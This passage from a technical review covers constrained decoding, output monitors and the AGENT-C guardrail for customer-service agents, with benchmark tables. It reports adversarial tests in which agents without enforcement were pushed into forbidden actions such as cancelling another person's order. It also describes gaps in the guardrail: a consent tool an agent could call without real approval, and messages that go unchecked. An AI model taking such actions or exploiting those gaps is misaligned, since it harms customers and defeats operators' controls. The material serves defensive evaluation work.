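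The mask's effect on accuracy is easier to isolate in models that already follow the format. On the task with eight names, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B wrote readable JSON every time without a mask. Using a mask to enforce only the format barely changed their accuracy, which rose from 15.3% to 15.8% for Qwen3 4B and stayed at 34.4% for Qwen3 8B.

Most of the gains with free reasoning came from adding more rules about the answer to the mask. With four names, the answer must have exactly four letters. In one run, the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya" as its answer. The mask did not let the model stop after three letters, and it wrote "oyaa". For Llama 3 8B, enforcing only the JSON format left accuracy at 53.6%, and adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71%. The shop could use a similar length rule for order numbers of a known length.

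Constraints on the reasoning were less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on competition problems from 62.2% to 55.6%, though it helped the other three models tested on those problems. A mask can also exclude the wording a model would have chosen. Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 94.6% to 85.8% when the words "positive" and "negative" were banned, leaving only substitutes such as "favorable" and "bad".

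Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, masking never makes a valid correct answer less likely, because the mask divides the answer's probability by the $Z$ values along its path, none of which is greater than 1. This does not contradict the distortion that Park and colleagues found, because the two papers compare masking with different things. In the lamp example, the correct answer "wrong item" has a probability of 10% with or without the mask, so the mask does no harm by this standard. Rejecting whole answers would have raised the probability to 92%. Here the mask mainly turns an illegal answer, which the shop would have caught, into a legal wrong one.

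A client can reduce this problem by having the model write an answer before the mask applies. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, in which the model first writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the constrained output with the draft in its context. The draft can raise what the paper calls feasible mass, the probability that the model puts on legal tokens, because that probability depends on the context. If the draft already concludes that the customer received the wrong item, the model is much more likely to start with `wrong`, and the mask changes little.

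Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar two-step design, in which one model reasons freely and another turns the result into JSON. On the letter task with four names, Llama 3 8B's reasoning led to 71.3% correct answers with this design, compared with 2% when the model had to put everything into masked JSON. The second step adds another call and, they report, nearly doubles token use. The design works with closed models because the caller can request a free draft in one call and send it back with a schema in the next.

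### What a chunk-level monitor does to the text

A chunk-level monitor delays the output but leaves the text unchanged unless it rejects something. Any loss of quality comes from what happens after a rejection.

False rejections change what the assistant says as well as how long it takes. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a precise sentence about refund conditions or a vague one, and both are acceptable. If the monitor wrongly rejects the precise sentence 90% of the time because it contains the words "full refund", resampling reduces its share from 50% to 9%. The customer gets a polite but less informative reply, and no one can tell from the monitor's log that the rejected sentences were fine.

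Kim and colleagues found that a filter can be safe for one model but reject good outputs from another. One of their filters rejected any program that began with blank space. This was safe for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because such outputs were almost always empty. But Gemma 3 12B often put a line break before a good program, and the filter rejected most of its outputs. A team that tunes its monitor on one model should therefore measure false rejections again after every upgrade. The study's results on summaries were more encouraging, since summaries filtered for leaked names contained about as much permitted information as unfiltered ones.

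Restarts can make a reply read awkwardly. If the customer has already seen "Here are the details of your order:" and the monitor then rejects the details, the next sentence has to explain why they are missing. Like `la` in the lamp example, the accepted sentence leaves the model with few acceptable continuations. If the program holds back a sentence or two before showing them to the customer, it can rewrite the introduction as well. In the bracket experiment by Botta and colleagues, going back several tokens worked far better than going back one, which suggests that this can help, although an experiment on brackets can't show whether prose would read better.

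Xiong and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of restarts alone. In their control test, random rejections had no consistent effect on accuracy. However, they measured whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, not whether the text was coherent.

Adding a reminder to the prompt affects everything the model writes next, including sentences unrelated to the rule. An assistant warned about unconfirmed identities may become guarded with a customer who only wants to know the opening hours. Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much wording matters. They gave Qwen3 8B nine wordings of the same letter task and extracted the answers from its free reasoning. Accuracy averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points across wordings. A leading model is probably less sensitive to wording. Alamdari and colleagues found no significant loss of task reward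 from reminders or their other interventions, but rewards in simulated games do not measure tone or helpfulness.

Monitors that choose between alternatives also reduce variety. Suppose the model writes a stock apology 20% of the time, and the monitor always ranks it as the safest option. If the monitor chooses among five samples, customers receive the apology 67% of the time, because that is how often at least one sample contains it. Botta and colleagues found this loss of variety in a test-writing experiment when the verifier chose among four or eight versions of each line. Resampling after a rejection reduces variety less, because the acceptable chunks at that point keep their relative probabilities. Variety hardly matters for a refund request, but a customer who asks the same question twice may need a different explanation the second time.

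None of these experiments measured how monitored customer-service replies read to customers. A shop could test this by running the monitor on half its conversations and only logging its verdicts on the other half. Raters who don't know which half a reply came from could then compare the replies where the monitor intervened with those where it would have intervened. Averaging over all conversations would hide the effect if the monitor rarely intervenes.

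## Experiments that compare enforcement with and without token probabilities

Developers who choose a closed model lose access to token probabilities, and few experiments have measured how that loss affects enforcement. Kamath and colleagues made the most direct measurement by running the open-weight and closed-model versions of their enforcement system, AGENT-C, on the same model.

### How AGENT-C checks a tool call

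AGENT-C keeps a trace, a list of the tool calls so far with their arguments, their results and the relevant database contents at the time. Developers write rules about the trace in a small language with predicates such as Before, After and Forall. The retail rule on order lookups requires an earlier identity check that found the owner of that particular order. In slightly simplified logical notation, with $t$ and $t'$ as positions in the trace, it is

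$$\forall t.\; \text{call}_t = \text{lookup}(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t.\; \text{call}_{t'} = \text{identify}(e) \,\wedge\, \text{result}_{t'} = \text{owner}(o)$$

The shop's LTL rule was looser. It would have let customers who had confirmed their own identity look up someone else's order.

Before a tool runs, AGENT-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses the logic solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. This check also finds contradictions between rules that LTL progression can miss. AGENT-C accepts the call only if Z3 confirms that such a continuation exists. If Z3 reaches its two-minute limit first, AGENT-C rejects the call, so no rule is broken.

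The trace doesn't include the agent's ordinary sentences, so the agent could still promise a forbidden refund in a message. When the agent writes a final reply instead of a tool call, AGENT-C checks only whether the rules allow the trace to end there. This check catches required actions that the agent hasn't taken, such as closing a file it opened.

### Two ways to generate a call

With access to token probabilities, AGENT-C builds a call piece by piece.

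1. The model writes the function's name under a grammar for tool calls.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, the software erases that argument and the model writes another.
3. When the call has all its arguments, the software fetches the database facts that the rules mention and runs the solver.
4. If the solver rejects the call, the software erases it from the function's name onward and tries again, with a penalty on the rejected version. The model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

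With a closed model, the program sends the prompt, waits for the complete response, extracts the call, checks the argument types and runs the same solver. If any check fails, it throws away the response and sends the whole prompt again.

Both procedures limit the number of attempts. When either reaches its limit, AGENT-C inserts a harmless call that records an error message, which then appears in the model's next prompt.

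Token probabilities help the model write a well-formed call and reduce the work needed for a retry. With or without them, the solver runs only on finished calls, so AGENT-C enforces the ordering rule on a whole chunk. One soundness theorem therefore covers both procedures: if the trace has complied with the rules so far and AGENT-C returns a call, the trace still complies with that call added. The proof doesn't depend on how the model produced the call. It covers every point where the algorithm can return one, and each requires a positive answer from the solver, except for the error-recording call, which no rule mentions.

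The guarantee depends on the facts in the trace and assumes that no other process changes the database during the check. A shop with several servers and human staff would have to ensure this. For rules that require the customer's explicit consent, the researchers added a tool that only records an approval, so an assistant that called it would satisfy the rule even if the customer had not agreed.

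### Backtracking against re-prompting on one model

The researchers used τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They compared AGENT-C with two other guardrails: DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy, and AgentSpec, which applies formal rules but can't refer to the database's contents. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B as percentages. A task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy.

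| Enforcement | Retail, policy obeyed | Retail, task completed | Airline, policy obeyed | Airline, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 11.3 | 34.7 | 12.0 |
| DynaGuard | 69.2 | 7.2 | 65.8 | 16.8 |
| AgentSpec | 85.8 | 29.4 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| AGENT-C, re-prompting | 100 | 36.52 | 100 | 36.73 |
| AGENT-C, backtracking | 100 | 42.11 | 100 | 39.27 |

The theorem predicts the two rows with 100% obedience, since the researchers measured obedience from the trace. The completion rates are more informative. Compared with no enforcement, re-prompting, which needs only text, raised completion by 82% as much as backtracking did on retail tasks and 91% as much on airline tasks.

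The agent completed 5.6 percentage points more of the retail tasks (about six tasks) and 2.5 points more of the airline tasks (about one task) with backtracking than with re-prompting. Either difference could be chance. The paper's summary gives the loss from re-prompting as "over 3 percentage points", which does not fit the airline result. The difference in average tokens per agent run is much larger.

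| Tasks | Procedure | Input tokens | Of these, re-sent | Output tokens | Of these, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Backtracking | 4,156 | 0 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail | Re-prompting | 5,437 | 1,439 | 600 | 257 |
| Airline | Backtracking | 3,885 | 0 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline | Re-prompting | 6,522 | 2,518 | 899 | 498 |

Subtracting the rejected tokens leaves 341 and 343 tokens for retail, and 392 and 401 for airlines. The two procedures therefore kept almost the same amount of text, and nearly all the extra output from re-prompting was rejected. At the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, without caching, re-prompting would cost 42% more for retail tasks and 85% more for airline tasks.

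The experiment doesn't show which part of the backtracking procedure made the difference, because the two versions differ in the grammar, the repair of single arguments, the penalty on rejected calls and the amount of text they discard. The count of rejected tokens also combines malformed calls with calls that broke a rule. Strict tool use on the provider's side would prevent many of the malformed calls, so a closed model today might waste fewer tokens than the table suggests.

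Temperature may also have affected the results. The researchers ran the Qwen models at a temperature of zero, and their published re-prompting algorithm sends the same prompt after each rejection until it reaches the attempt limit, so a model will mostly repeat the rejected call. Varying the prompt or the sampling might have worked better. These results also come from one small model on two sets of tasks. The gap may be much larger or smaller for a leading model, which makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

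### Closed models and hostile customers

Kamath and colleagues also ran the re-prompting version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025. Besides the ordinary tasks, they wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the customer tries to do something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. They counted an agent as causing harm if it made the sequence of calls they had listed as malicious for that task. The figures are percentages, first without AGENT-C and then with it.

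| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks, policy obeyed | Ordinary tasks, completed | Adversarial tasks, policy obeyed | Adversarial tasks, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 23.5 → 100 | 29.4 → 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 47.1 → 100 | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 100 | 3.9 → 0 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 78.4 → 100 | 2.0 → 0 |

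Enforcement did not reduce the completion rate in any row, partly because the scoring gave no credit to an agent that skipped the identity check and then processed the return correctly. The adversarial percentages come from very few cases. Sonnet's 29.4%, for example, is five tasks out of 17. Still, Sonnet obeyed the retail policy in only four of those 17 tasks, compared with 93% of the ordinary ones, so tests with only cooperative customers would have understated the shop's risk.

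For the closed models, the researchers compared AGENT-C only with no enforcement at all. They left out DynaGuard and AgentSpec because neither can guarantee that an agent follows the policy. A simpler checker might have prevented the same harm, because AgentSpec reduced harm to zero on the adversarial retail tasks with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, although those agents still broke other parts of the policy.

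With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds with no guardrail, 480 with AGENT-C (44% more), 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. In adversarial conversations, which are shorter, AGENT-C raised the average from 28 seconds to 50. Some of the added time may come from the extra steps in a compliant conversation, such as the identity check.

Developers have to write the rules in AGENT-C's own language, which takes some skill. When Sonnet 4.5 translated the English retail policy instead, Qwen3-8B obeyed the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks.

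### Rewriting a closed model's draft under constraint

In AGENT-C's procedure for closed models, the closed model still chooses the wording of each call. In 2024, Geng and colleagues tried to combine a closed model's ability with real token-level constraints. In their method, SketchGCD, the closed model writes an unconstrained draft. A small model on the client's computer then receives the original input, the draft and a few worked examples, and writes the final answer under a token mask.

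The main test was to extract facts from text as triples, such as "Mona Lisa, located in, Louvre Museum". Each part of a triple had to come from a catalogue of 1.5 million entities and 857 relations in Wikidata, a public database. Without constraints, 37% of GPT-4's triples on the SynthIE-text dataset contained an entity or relation outside the catalogue. The table gives F1 scores on that dataset, with LLaMA-2-7B as the small rewriting model.

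| Model writing the draft | No constraint | SketchGCD | Direct constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 52.4 | not possible |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23.8 | 45.1 | not possible |
| Claude 2.1 | 26.8 | 42.5 | not possible |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 29.4 | 43.6 | 55.8 |

The last row shows what indirect access costs. The same 70-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 points higher when the mask acted on its own tokens than when a smaller model rewrote its draft. It even scored above GPT-4 with SketchGCD, although GPT-4 was far stronger without constraints. On a second dataset, Wiki-NRE, GPT-4 with SketchGCD came out ahead, by 46.1 to 42.3. (An appendix to the paper contradicts the table on one point. It gives GPT-4's SynthIE-text score as 45.6 with SketchGCD and 45.8 without, so the gain for GPT-4 is less certain than the gains for the weaker models.)

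A rewriting model can also damage a good draft. In a second task, the models had to break sentences into trees of nested grammatical parts. SketchGCD raised GPT-4's share of valid trees from 86% to 92.5%. But the share of answers that left out words from the sentence also rose, from 2.3% to 6% for GPT-4 and from 2.3% to 16.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The grammar checked brackets and labels but could not require every word.

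Geng and colleagues use a sentence about the Mona Lisa, which hangs in the Musée du Louvre, to show how valid output can be wrong. The catalogue lists that museum only as "Louvre Museum", but it also contains "Musée d'Orsay". The model starts with "Musée", which the mask allows because a permitted name begins that way. The mask then blocks "du Louvre", which leaves the model with "d'Orsay". The answer is a valid triple that puts the painting in the wrong museum. The lamp refund went wrong in the same way, when `la` led to "late".

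Beam search reduces this error by keeping and comparing several partial answers, so "Louvre Museum" can still be chosen after "Musée" reaches a dead end. With LLaMA-2-7B under direct constraints on Wiki-NRE, keeping two partial answers instead of one raised F1 from 25.8 to 32.8, and keeping eight raised it only to 33.4. Beam search needs token probabilities, so the client can use it on the local model but not on the closed one.

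Providers' structured outputs have removed the most common reason to use SketchGCD. The shop can now get a valid refund request from the closed model without running a second model. SketchGCD is still useful for outputs that these features can't handle. Grammatical trees nest to any depth, which Anthropic's schemas don't allow, and a catalogue of 1.5 million names would be hard to fit into any request. Schemas for ordinary business documents can also exceed the limits. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on data extraction, and all three rejected its résumé schema. When the same schema was put in the prompt instead, 26 of 42 answers were valid.

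Newer methods such as Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding still generate an unconstrained draft and then rewrite it under constraints. Nguyen and colleagues found that a token mask helped even when a second model only had to extract a plain-text answer from the first model's reasoning.

### Masks against retries and prompts in 2026

*Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (Rath, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the mask. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, translated 200 descriptions into MLIR, a kind of code used inside compilers. With token masks and up to five retries, 52.0% of its programs were valid. When it wrote freely and a checker rejected bad programs afterwards, with the same number of retries, 24.5% were valid.

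Unconstrained generation without retries had produced valid programs for 20.0% of descriptions, so the retries helped very little. If the model had had a 20% chance on every description, five independent attempts would have included a valid program 67% of the time. The model probably kept failing on the same descriptions. The mask restricted it to legal continuations, which it seldom kept to without the mask.

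Rath's system checks, among other things, that each variable exists and has the right type. Rath proves that this check accepts the same programs whether it runs during generation or afterwards. As with AGENT-C's two procedures, the rule is equally strict either way, and the difference is how often the model's output passes.

Rath's other comparison resembles a practical choice between a weaker model that a team can mask and a stronger one whose output it can only check. On basic arithmetic code, the masked SmolLM2 averaged 53.2% validity, behind the unmasked StarCoder2-15B at 66.8%. On linear algebra, it reached 80.0%, while the best of three much larger models reached 58.7%. The larger models ran in a compressed form, which may have lowered their scores. Valid programs were not always correct, and only 8 of the 22 valid linear algebra programs that Rath ran against a reference computed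 the right function.

Other comparisons favour prompts over masks, though some of the losses come from how the researchers applied the constraint. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model made correct function calls 83.0% of the time when a prompt guided its choice of function, and 63.5% when software forced a valid function name. All the failures in the forced version were in the arguments. The software had inserted the start of the call as a block of text that was split into tokens differently from the model's own writing, and the model continued it badly. A monitor that resumes from an accepted prefix could have the same problem.

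*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on school mathematics, and was less accurate than an optimised prompt. The fast engines described earlier compute a mask in a small fraction of a millisecond, so a slowdown this large is due more to the software than to masking in general.

The effect of enforcement also depends on the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it through a grammar. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues had found mostly gains under their strict scoring, so a developer has to test the model, schema and engine together.

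### Earlier checks and better feedback without probabilities

A client that can't mask tokens can still check output before it is complete. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) check Rust programs while the model is still writing them. Their software closes open brackets and fills gaps with placeholders so that the ordinary Rust compiler can read the unfinished program. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the client stops the stream and sends the model the partial program with the error message.

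The researchers tested seven models, including the closed models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on translating C programs into Rust and on using recently changed software libraries. On average, 65.9% of the outputs failed to compile without feedback, 20.7% with feedback on finished files, and 13.1% when the client also checked during generation. With these earlier checks, the typical error report came three lines after the mistake instead of 89. The earlier checks also saved time because the models wrote less code that built on their mistakes. Feedback on finished files alone added an average of 233 seconds per task, compared with 135 with the earlier checks added.

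No constrained decoder exists for the whole of Rust, so the researchers could not compare their method with a mask. They do identify an advantage of their method, which is that a model that receives an error message can go back and correct the cause. A mask can't undo an earlier mistake, such as when CodeLlama-7B declared a constant that it later had to change.

The content of the feedback can matter more than the number of retries. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) compared raw error output with feedback sorted into labelled fields, on 15 games. With four calls allowed, both models tested solved 47 percentage points more of the games when they received labelled feedback. Raising the limit from four calls to eight did not help the models that received raw errors. Ordinary prose with the same repair information worked about as well, so the benefit came from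 the information rather than the layout. AGENT-C's re-prompting results might therefore improve if the message named the missing step, such as the identity check.

The number of retries also varies widely between closed models. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) had nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answer questions in three steps, each with its own schema in the prompt, and retried every invalid answer with the error attached. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 3.04 attempts per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96, where the minimum was three. The most common fault was a Markdown code fence around the JSON. Removing the fence made only 48% of those answers valid, because the rest broke another rule, usually a length limit. The error message for a fenced answer didn't report the second fault, so a model that removed the fence could still fail on the next attempt.
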